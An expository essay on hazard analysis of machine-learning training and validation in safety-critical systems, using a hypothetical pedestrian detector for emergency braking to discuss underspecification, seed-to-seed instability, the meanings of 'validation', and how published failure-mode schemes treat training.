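# Hazard Analysis of Machine-Learning Training and Validation

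## What hazard analysis asks and what training does

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to identify the ways a system could injure people or damage property, and to trace each one to causes they can control. They applied it to chemical plants and aircraft long before machine learning was important to either. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. This adjustment is called training, and it replaces writing the decisive rules by hand. When a trained model helps control a car's brakes or read a medical scan, a safety analyst has to ask whether training itself can produce a model that makes the whole system dangerous, even if the training program has no bugs and the examples are sound.

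The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a functional safety assessment, the standard procedure for systems whose failure can hurt someone. Engineers then estimate how likely and severe each hazard is, devise mitigations, write safety requirements, design the system, check it, maintain it and document the result. The order matters because a hazard missed in the first step gets no safeguard in the later ones.

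### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

A hypothetical car with automatic emergency braking illustrates the terms. Its camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, which gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian in the car's path. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a pedestrian and a separate controller applies the brakes. The developers train the detector on 400,000 images and tune it on 10,000 validation encounters, each of which is one approach of the car to one pedestrian. They require the detector to miss at most 1 encounter in 100, where a miss is an encounter in which no report comes early enough for the brakes to help. All these figures are illustrative.

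The system has two hazards:

- **H1:** the car does not brake for a pedestrian.
- **H2:** the car brakes without cause, and the driver behind may run into it.

The limit of 1 miss in 100 applies only to H1. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would meet it, but the car would be undrivable. Lowering the detection threshold generally makes H1 rarer and H2 more frequent, so an analyst needs to know how often each occurs.

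### From a component's error to an injury

The vocabulary comes mostly from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), reproduces the standard's core definitions for engineers who want to use AI in safety functions. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

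Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines terms for what goes wrong inside the system. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required". A failure mode is the manner in which the failure occurs, and Electropedia's examples are a valve that does not open and a software timeout that runs out too early. The effect is the consequence of the failure, which can be inside or beyond the failed item, according to Electropedia's *failure effect* (2015). The cause is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure, and these can arise as early as specification or design, according to Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024).

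For the braking system, one such chain runs as follows.

| Term | In the braking example |
|---|---|
| Cause | Training ended with parameters that give low scores to people in dark clothing |
| Failure mode | A pedestrian is present and the detector reports none |
| Effect | The controller receives no report and sends no command to the brakes |
| Hazard (H1) | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
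| Hazardous event | The car reaches the crossing at speed with the pedestrian on it |
| Harm | The car injures the pedestrian |

The sequence can stop at any step, for example if the driver brakes or the pedestrian jumps clear. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard that contains the original definitions, notes that a hazardous event harms people only if they are exposed to its consequences and cannot escape them. The textbook chapter *Safety* likewise says that a hazard is necessary but not sufficient for an accident.

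A hazard can also have several possible causes. The example in *Safety* is a sidewalk delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognize pedestrians. A wrong prediction by its detection model could put it in that condition, but so could a misjudgement of the right speed for the road, a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes. Analysts therefore work in both directions. In a forward analysis, they start from a component's possible errors and ask which hazards could follow. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the best-known method of this kind. In a backward analysis, they start from a hazard and look for everything that could cause it. For H1, the forward analysis starts from "pedestrian present, none reported". The backward analysis starts from the car failing to brake, and the possible causes include a dirty lens or a worn brake line as well as the detector.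 Neither analysis guarantees that the analysts have found everything.

Because the hazards belong to the car, a better detector does not necessarily make the car safer. *Safety* borrows an illustration from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if the tank does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Halving the detector's miss rate is like thickening the walls. It is worth doing, but it does not address what happens to the pedestrians the detector still misses.

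### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers sort failures into random and systematic ones and treat the two very differently. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, describes a failure that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. Nobody can predict when a particular camera will fail, but IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes that the failure rate may still be predictable, which is enough to calculate probabilities. If 1 camera in 10,000 fails each year, a fleet of 100,000 cars will lose about ten a year, and a second camera in each car will cover nearly all of those losses if the two fail independently.

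A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause. Under the definition that ISO/IEC reproduce, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. A software bug is the usual example. Replacing the computer or adding a second one that runs the same program does not help.

According to the IEC standard, the probability of systematic failures also cannot in general be quantified, yet the standard sets numerical targets for safety functions. The most demanding target that a single system may claim, if it seldom has to act, is an average of one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. Developers may consider the target achieved for systematic failures if they have met all of the standard's requirements. For these failures, the figure therefore rests on the quality of the engineering process rather than on a count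 of failures.

A miss by the pedestrian detector is a systematic failure, although it looks random because it happens in about 1 encounter in 100. With its parameters fixed, the detector gives essentially the same score each time it receives the same image, and two copies of it will miss the same pedestrian. The chance comes from the traffic, which determines which pedestrians the car meets. Developers can measure how often misses occur, but the rate depends on both the detector and its surroundings. If the owner moves to a town with dimmer street lighting, the rate can rise even though the parameters stay the same.

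According to ISO/IEC, engineers concentrated on random failures when they built safety functions purely in hardware, and turned to systematic failures as software spread. They now know a great deal about avoiding systematic failures in conventional programs, but much of that knowledge depends on having a specification to compare with the code. Developers of machine-learning functions rely less on a specification and more on data, so ISO/IEC extend the catalogue of measures against systematic failure to cover AI. The IEC has also begun to revise the parent standard, and its 2025 draft of a third edition of the definitions adds terms for artificial intelligence.

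### What training computes

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) says that AI applications pose new risks because they learn their behaviour from large volumes of data rather than following fixed rules set by developers. It gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of noise in the image.

The mechanism is simple to write down. Let f(x; θ) be the detector's score for image x, where θ stands for all the parameters. Each of the n training images xᵢ carries a label yᵢ, which is 1 if a pedestrian is in the car's path and 0 if not. A loss function ℓ measures how far a score is from its label. A common choice is −ln(score) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − score) when it is 0. For an image that does contain a pedestrian, a score of 0.9 then costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training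 seeks parameters that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ], with n = 400,000.

No formula yields the best θ for a neural network directly, so the training program approaches a good one in small steps. It starts from random values and computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the list of numbers that tells how fast the average loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

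θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)).

This is one update of gradient descent. The learning rate η, which the developers choose, sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2.0 and η is 0.01, the update changes the parameter to 0.48. Computing the gradient over all 400,000 images at every step would be slow, so programs usually estimate it from a small random batch. With batches of 100, one pass through the data takes 4,000 updates, and training usually takes many passes.

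Two features of the formula for L matter to a safety analyst. First, it contains no term for speed, distance or injury. Unless the developers add weights, a low score for a child five metres ahead raises L by exactly as much as an equally low score for an adult at the far end of the street. Second, it averages the loss over all the images. Suppose that 400 of the 400,000 images show people in dark clothing at night. If the loss on each of those images rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.001, and a drop of barely more than 0.001 in the loss on each of the other images cancels it. An update that makes the detector worse at night can therefore lower L. The National Academies describe the same tendency in machine-learning methods generally, which favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones.

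The labelled images also serve as the model's specification, because they define a correct output, as a written specification does for an ordinary program. The National Academies note that a specification made of examples is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers have to assume that the model's outputs vary smoothly between the examples.

### Training, validation and test sets

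A low loss on the training images is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones, because training fits the parameters to the training images. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. The original text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines all three. Developers use training data to fit the learnable parameters, here θ. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters" and its learning process. Testing data provide an independent evaluation, meant to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

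In the braking example, the developers might train twenty candidate detectors with different learning rates and numbers of passes, run them all on the 10,000 validation encounters, and keep the best. They would set the threshold on the same encounters. No gradient step uses these encounters, but they still determine which detector and threshold go into the product. The winning candidate probably scored best partly by luck with this particular set, so its score there tends to overstate how well it will do on the road. The test set can correct for that only if the developers keep it out of every earlier choice.

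### Two meanings of "validation"

Safety engineers used the term "validation" before machine-learning practitioners did, and they mean something different by it. As the National Academies explain the terms, engineers verify a system by checking that they built it correctly, and validate it by checking that they built the right system, one fit for its safety purpose. A detector that misses 1 encounter in 120 passes verification against the limit of 1 in 100, but the car fails validation if that limit was too lax for the roads on which people will drive it.

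*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, notes that AI developers often use "validation" to mean data curation or model tuning. The FDA defines it differently, following the device regulation then in force, as confirmation by objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The draft advises manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their marketing submissions. It groups those activities under "development" and reserves "test data" for verification and validation. An engineer's work with a validation set therefore counts as development under the FDA's terms, while what the engineer calls testing can be part of validation.

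A safety assessor can misread the word "validated" in a developer's report. Suppose the report says that the detector "was validated on 10,000 encounters and missed 80". The assessor might take this as independent proof that the detector meets its requirement by a comfortable margin, when the developer 
picked it out of twenty detectors because it missed only 80 of those encounters. Longer names prevent the confusion. "Validation set" can refer to the data that guide tuning and selection, and "safety validation" to the engineering check on the finished system. For the braking system, safety validation covers the whole car, with its brakes and driver, and has to address H2 as well as H1.

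## Deciding whether training is a source of failure in its own right

An analyst working backward from H1, in which the car does not brake for a pedestrian, comes to the detector and then to whatever made it miss the pedestrian. That could be a bug in the training program, or it could be bad images or labels. The case for listing training itself as a third cause depends on how a model gets its parameters, which differs from how programmers implement a requirement in ordinary software.

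### From a requirement to a set of parameters

Suppose the brake controller must send its command within 50 milliseconds of a report. A reviewer can find the code that implements this requirement and check it. If the command comes late, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the functional safety standard for road vehicles assumes this link between requirement and code for all software. Developers specify in full what a component must do, then verify each more detailed version against the one before.

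The detector must miss at most 1 encounter in 100, but no line of code implements that limit. The developers train the detector to reduce a proxy, the average loss on the labelled images, and then judge it by its misses on the validation encounters. Because examples replace a written specification, developers have trouble tracing a particular behaviour to a particular statement, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the ISO/IEC report word for word. They also find it harder to keep safeguards independent. In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards that do not interfere with one another, and can test each one separately. If developers add images of cyclists to a detector's training data to reduce one risk, those images may also change how the detector responds to people on foot.

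A proxy is usually not enough, because many sets of parameters score well on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference.

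If β − 1/D is 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the early counts equally well. At the outbreak's peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on its initial guess for D, even if the program is correct and the counts are accurate.

The detector can have the same problem. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 validation encounters involve people in dark clothing at night, and that two training runs with different random seeds produce detectors A and B.

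| | Misses among 200 people in dark clothing at night | Misses in the other 9,800 encounters | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Detector B | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Both detectors stay within the limit, but A misses 5% of the people in dark clothing at night and B misses 30%. Neither the limit nor the total gives the developers a reason to prefer A. If they happen to keep B, the car will be dangerous to people who walk at night in dark clothing, even though the program worked correctly and the images and labels are sound.

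Once the developers know about the problem, they can add a separate limit for dark clothing at night. They cannot do this for every condition that might matter, because nobody can list them all. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian, and suggest partial ones instead. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections, though it would not help the developers choose between A and B.

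### Four traits of learned components

Salay and colleagues list four traits of learned components that affect safety or make it harder to assess. Developers train these components on a subset of the inputs that can occur in use, and the subset may under-represent dangerous cases, which are often rare. The components also have an error rate, so designers of the surrounding system must expect occasional failures. Developers can estimate that rate only statistically, and a particular car may experience a different one. Many of the components are opaque, which makes it hard for an assessor to be confident that they work as intended.

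The remaining trait, instability, bears most directly on whether training is a separate cause of failure, because it can appear even when the training set stays the same. Neural networks are trained by local search, which can end at different parameters each time. In 2017 Salay and colleagues were concerned mainly with the parameters themselves. Two models can differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike, so engineers may be unable to reuse their debugging or assessment of one model on the next. Salay and colleagues left open how differently two such models might behave.

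### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues investigated this in 2020 with an experiment repeated in several fields. They trained the same kind of model many times on the same data, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the models scored nearly equally on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. A defect caused by a mismatch between the training data and the real task should be roughly the same in all the models, whereas a defect caused by an underspecified procedure should vary from model to model.

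| Task | Models | Held-out performance | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image network | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| The same task with a larger network, pre-trained on 300 million images | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
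| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, with the language model BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's gender associations and women's actual share of each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | Score of 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale for rare events | Records with shifted times and fewer laboratory tests: lower scores and a wider spread |

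The ResNet-50 models' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, but with a change in brightness their standard deviation was only 0.3 points. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's score on ordinary photographs and its score on corrupted ones, so choosing the model with the best held-out score gives little protection against this kind of defect.

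The medical results are closer to a safety problem but rest on less data. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera. Ten models for skin conditions seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. Two types stood out. Random variation in a small sample could explain the difference for one of them. The difference for the other looked more systematic, though D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

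One experiment compared two models for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their random seeds. Shifting the times in the patient records changed some of both models' decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different moments. Such changes can delay or suppress a warning. The experiment did not measure harm to patients.

### Newer evidence

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) reproduced the effect in a newer kind of system in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of recorded English six times, always from the same initial parameters. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest on the second.

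A test set that is too small could produce such a spread by chance. Ginjala and colleagues checked this for accents by enlarging their test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank by a factor of nine, but the spread between seeds hardly changed.

They also found that the seed mattered much less when they trained on 960 hours of more varied speech. They compared its influence with that of a design choice, how much the model compresses the audio. With 460 hours, the seed had a larger influence than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures, but with 960 hours, on only 6. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because the spread had grown when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech. All of these results concern one family of models, one language and the adaptation of an existing model rather than training from scratch.

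The size of the effect depends strongly on what developers measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports an 83% gap over ten seeds between the models with the most and least certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the output. Picard (2021) found a gap of only 0.5% over 50 seeds for ordinary accuracy on photographs. The 2026 paper also cites Jordan (2023), who found that seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better, on average, on a second. Some differences between runs are therefore luck with a particular test set and would disappear on the road.

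*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging, where researchers often compare trained models. In simulations, variation between seeds raised the amount of evidence needed to call one model better. The work is preliminary and takes its estimates of that variation from earlier studies.

### A retraining test

An analyst can turn the same experiment into a practical test for assigning a cause. For the braking system, it could run as follows:

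1. Fix the data and the program, and define the failure as a rate, such as the share of people in dark clothing at night whom the detector misses.
2. Train several more detectors with different seeds. In a separate series, change settings that the developers had no safety reason to prefer, such as the learning rate or the number of passes.
3. Set aside any detector with a clearly worse validation score, since ordinary testing would have caught it.
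4. Measure the failure rate of the others on the same set of night encounters.

If five detectors miss 5%, 30%, 8%, 22% and 6% of these people, the failure depends on the training run, and training belongs on the list of causes. If all five miss about 30%, the analyst should first examine what they share, including the images, labels, loss function and network design. Small differences mean little, because with 200 encounters and a true miss rate of 10%, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about two percentage points.

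Training may still be the cause of a failure that appears with every seed, because runs that differ only in their seeds share every other choice. D'Amour and colleagues expect that also changing the optimization method, batch size or initialization scheme would reveal many more models with equal scores, and they regard their own results as an underestimate. Step 2 includes a second series for this reason.

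The small number of runs is another weakness. If 1 run in 10 produces a dangerous detector, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs will produce none. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and few developers can afford to train a large model 29 times. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) is more typical, comparing seven training setups for an object detector with four seeds each. It warns that its intervals describe only those four runs, not the uncertainty over new photographs.

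Even a clear positive result does not identify the exact mechanism. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, the seed could act only through data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Turning dropout off left 78% of the spread on their main fairness measure, which points to data order. However, they did not control the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers, so they could not rule it out as a contributor. A bug whose effect depends on timing can also appear in one run and vanish in the next. The test therefore supplements a review of the training code rather than replacing it.

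### Are these just systematic failures?

A sceptic may reply that safety engineers' category of systematic failure already covers all this. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats software failures in general as systematic and gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same variable at the wrong time.

Salay and colleagues concede that learned components have faults of their own, in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they find no new failure modes, because each of these faults leads to an incorrect output for some input, as most bugs do.

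Failures caused by training are systematic and do not need a third category, because the seed introduces chance into training but not into the finished detector. Training still needs its own entry among the causes of systematic failure, because many of the established remedies do not work on it. ISO 26262 lists 34 techniques for developing individual software components, and Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of them do not apply to a learned component at all. One of these is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained network.

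Ladkin (2024) similarly observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that IEC 61508's techniques do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. The ISO/IEC report was meant to help, but Ladkin notes that it contains guidance but no requirements.

Newer automotive guidance applies established methods to new causes of failure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, includes a safety analysis to find the causes of faults in the AI system. For this analysis, the paper recommends methods that engineers also use for conventional systems, including FMEA, HAZOP (which uses guide words to find deviations) and STPA (which looks for unsafe control actions).

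### Are the data the real source?

Many apparent training defects do come from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The marks were good evidence of cancer in the training images, so a model needed them to reach the best possible score. But they would not be there yet in a clinic where the model helps to make the diagnosis. Retraining with another seed would not fix this, so an analyst using the retraining test would correctly look for the cause in the data.

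Automotive engineers take training seriously as a source of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that the data sets also carry a "safety load", and ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for them, from requirements to maintenance.

However, detectors A and B learned from the same images, so the difference between them cannot come from the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk, and it lists the learning process separately from the data sets among the things to consider when modelling faults.

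A defender of the data explanation can still argue that better data would have made A and B alike. Ginjala and colleagues' experiment with 960 hours of speech partly supports this, since more varied data reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. However, a preliminary result from the kidney study suggests that changing the training procedure can be enough. D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without the time stamps, and it did as well on held-out data as the models that had them, so developers could remove an undesirable dependence without collecting new records.

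Both explanations can be true. The images don't determine how the detector should treat dark clothing at night, so the result depends on the training run. An analyst should record both causes, because each suggests a different safeguard. The developers can collect more images of people in dark clothing, or test every candidate detector on such people and reject B.

### Does safety belong to the system instead?

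The remaining objection is that any search for faults inside a component starts in the wrong place. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns that a focus on failing parts overlooks failures that emerge only at the level of the whole system. Salay and colleagues describe one such hazard, in which a driver trusts the car's steering assistance too much and stops watching the road. That driver can crash even if no component malfunctions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) therefore calls for a hazard analysis of every software product that contains machine learning, using a modified form of STPA. It is a position paper that argues for the method but does not test it.

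A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how problems in a component can combine with problems in the wider system. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. In Ladkin's account, the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. The car was also using Uber's automatic braking system instead of the one Volvo had installed, and Uber's did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A steadier classifier might have saved her, but an analysis confined to the classifier would have missed that Volvo's braking system might have saved her too.

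Training still belongs on the list of causes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) connects the two levels for an emergency braking system that uses a learned detector to recognize signs. Its fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure down to its possible causes, has one branch for random hardware failures and another for insufficient performance of the detector. The tree stops at the detector's performance, but an analyst could extend that branch to the data, the code and the training run.

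The objection does determine where to begin, because the retraining test has to be applied to a particular failure, and only an analysis of the whole car can show which failures are dangerous. The difference between A and B matters a great deal if the camera is the car's only means of detecting a person in dark clothing, but it may contribute very little to H1 if a radar can apply the brakes independently.

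## Marking off the training phase and listing its failure modes

An analyst who lists training as a cause must then decide which steps of the project count as training. If the boundary is vague, the data team and the training team may each assume that the other is responsible for a check.

For practical purposes, the training phase starts with a prepared dataset and ends with a model whose parameters are fixed. In the braking example, it covers choosing the network design and learning rate, training the twenty candidates, and selecting one detector and its threshold. Selection is included because it also affects what goes into the car. Collecting and labelling the images comes before the phase, and driving with the detector comes after it.

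*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for gathering safety evidence, starts its "model learning" stage at the same point. That stage includes choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers select rather than fit to the data. AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a learned component, also separates data management, model development and verification, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (2026).

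### What five published schemes assign to training

Several papers list what can go wrong in a machine-learning project. *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pereira and Thomas, 2020) names hazards in each of five project phases. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes 24 "AI hazards" that can arise between planning and maintenance. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources for general-purpose models, such as large language models.

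Two further schemes come from standards bodies. ISO/IEC divide the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. Training falls under the second. For each stage, analysts choose the properties they want in the particular case and derive acceptance criteria from them. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the ISO/IEC draft, gives robustness, verifiability and interpretability as examples. ISO/IEC note that the three stages are not a life cycle, so an analyst still has to match them to the steps of a project. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, lists failure modes for use in an FMEA.

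| Scheme | Where training belongs | What the scheme assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Thomas | Model development | Model mismatch, algorithm bias, parameter mismatch, performance-measure mismatch, error rate, lack of interpretability |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Modelling | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, unreliability in corner cases, lack of robustness, poor estimates of uncertainty; four more hazards shared with other stages, including poor design choices |
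| ISO/IEC | Knowledge induction | No fixed list; analysts select properties case by case |
| ECSS | Outside the safety analysis | Nothing; the failure modes describe the finished model (function not performed, performed wrongly or at the wrong time; inputs or outputs of the wrong amount, value, range or type) |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Model development, divided into data, training and fine-tuning | For training: inputs designed to fool the model, robustness that declines during training, misuse of robustness guarantees, misleading confidence scores; for fine-tuning: eight more |

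Most of these entries are not hazards in the sense of H1 and H2, which concern the whole car. Schnitzer and colleagues use "AI hazard" for an underlying cause that keeps a system from doing what its designers intended. Pereira and Thomas include an error rate, which measures how often a model fails but not how it fails. Before using such a list, an analyst should rewrite each entry as something that can happen to a particular model. For example, "lack of robustness" could become "the detector stops reporting a pedestrian when the image gets slightly darker".

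Schnitzer and colleagues also classify each entry by life-cycle stage, level and mode, which determine when, where and how developers deal with the hazard. The level is either the AI software or the wider application, including hardware and surroundings. The mode is technical, procedural or socio-technical. A technical hazard has a metric. For overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data, the metric is the gap between training and validation performance. A procedural hazard, such as a poor design choice, has no metric, so the developer writes down the reasons for the choice and a second person reviews them. Socio-technical hazards, which include lack of explainability, need both metrics and human judgement.

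They tried the method on a neural network that detects dangerous ground faults in power grids. They dismissed discriminatory bias because the data contained only voltages and currents, and kept lack of robustness because real measurements are noisy. The trial consisted of four hours of interviews with the lead data scientist and a domain expert, and the paper works through only four of the hazards. The trial shows that people can use the list but cannot show whether the list is complete.

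### Three failures under different names

Poor generalization and opacity appear in four of the five schemes, though often under other names and in other phases. Only two schemes touch on instability.

| Scheme | Instability | Poor generalization | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Thomas | Parameter mismatch | Inadequate distribution and insufficient dataset size, both under data management | Lack of interpretability |
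| Schnitzer and colleagues | No entry | Over- and underfitting; unreliability in corner cases | Lack of explainability |
| ISO/IEC | A remark that scores vary with the division of the data | Overfitting; data drift | Degree of transparency and explainability |
| ECSS failure modes | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | No entry under training | Robust overfitting | Interpretability, under evaluation |

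Pereira and Thomas's entry on parameter mismatch comes closest to describing instability. They observe that the same training process can produce different results because developers can initialize the parameters and tune the hyperparameters in several ways. ISO/IEC mention a related effect in cross-validation, where developers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on the rest. The scores can change depending on how the data is divided, which ISO/IEC treat as a reason for statistical evaluation rather than as a failure.

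The entry "lack of robustness" in Schnitzer and colleagues' list concerns small changes to the input, which makes it different from instability. Detector B from the earlier example could pass a robustness test because it may miss the same people in dark clothing even when their images become slightly brighter or noisier. Only a second training run with another seed, which might produce detector A, would reveal the instability. Nothing in the list would prompt an analyst to try one.

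The schemes disagree about what causes poor generalization. Pereira and Thomas attribute overfitting to a dataset that is too small, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues attribute it to modelling. Both causes can apply to the same detector, and its developers might reduce overfitting by collecting more images or by regularization, which ISO/IEC describe as adding a penalty for large parameters to the training loss. The analyst can list the failure once, under training, where it first becomes measurable, and enter both the data and the training settings as possible causes.

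Gipiškis and colleagues' "robust overfitting" is narrower. It can occur in adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. As training continues, the model can become less robust on test data, so the number of training passes is a possible cause.

Opacity is harder to classify. Pereira and Thomas concede that a model nobody can interpret may not be a hazard, but they list it because interpretability helps people find where a model fails. Gipiškis and colleagues discuss opacity under evaluation, although they describe their categories as an aid to searching rather than a taxonomy. Opacity makes other failures harder to find and trace, but it is not itself a failure to detect pedestrians, since an opaque detector could in principle report every one in time. The analyst should therefore record it next to each failure mode it conceals rather than in its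 own row.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether to analyse training at all. ECSS treats the model as the smallest unit of software and assumes that training has no safety-relevant aspects, especially none that become part of the resulting system. This simplifies the FMEA because engineers can complete it without knowing how the model works. For example, they can classify a detector's failure to spot a pedestrian as "performed wrongly" without identifying the cause.

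The handbook's example makes the assumption hard to defend. A model estimates a lander's distance from the surface of the Moon, and if the engines fire too late, the lander crashes. ECSS lists two possible causes: a failed distance sensor, and too few examples of certain input values in the training and test data. The second sensor that ECSS suggests could save the lander in either case, but only an analysis of how developers made the model would lead anyone to look for the missing examples. But ECSS excludes the most critical category of space software from the handbook's scope, which limits the consequences of the assumption.

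The ECSS list is still useful for checking the other lists. Every failure mode of training should lead to at least one wrong, late or missing output from the finished detector. A failure mode that leads to none cannot affect the brakes, so it cannot contribute to H1 or H2.

### Rules for borderline items

Some failure modes could belong to training or to a neighbouring phase. A useful test is whether the developers could correct the failure mode and retrain with the same dataset and requirements. If they could, it belongs to training. If they would need different data, it belongs to data preparation, and if they would have to reconsider what the detector must achieve, it belongs to the requirements.

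**Loss function.** Pereira and Thomas place the loss function under requirements, because a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Schnitzer and colleagues count it among the design decisions for the model. The analyst can divide it between requirements and training. It is a requirement that missing a pedestrian at 5 metres be treated as worse than missing one at 50. Expressing this in a formula is part of training, since the developers can change the formula and reuse the images. For example, if they multiply the loss by 10 for pedestrians close to the car, a score of 0.1 for a nearby child gives a loss of 23.0 instead of 2.30. If the multiplier is too small, training has failed to reflect the requirement, but if nobody has considered distance, the requirement itself is missing.

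**Data split.** Splitting the data belongs to data preparation, where Pereira and Thomas place it, as do Schnitzer and colleagues. If images from one encounter are in both the training and validation sets, the validation score will be too good, and the developers need a new split. Schnitzer and colleagues' entry also covers the use of test data during development. A developer who compares the twenty candidates on the test set makes this mistake during training, even if the split was correct. The analyst should therefore list "faulty split" under data and "test set used for tuning" under training.

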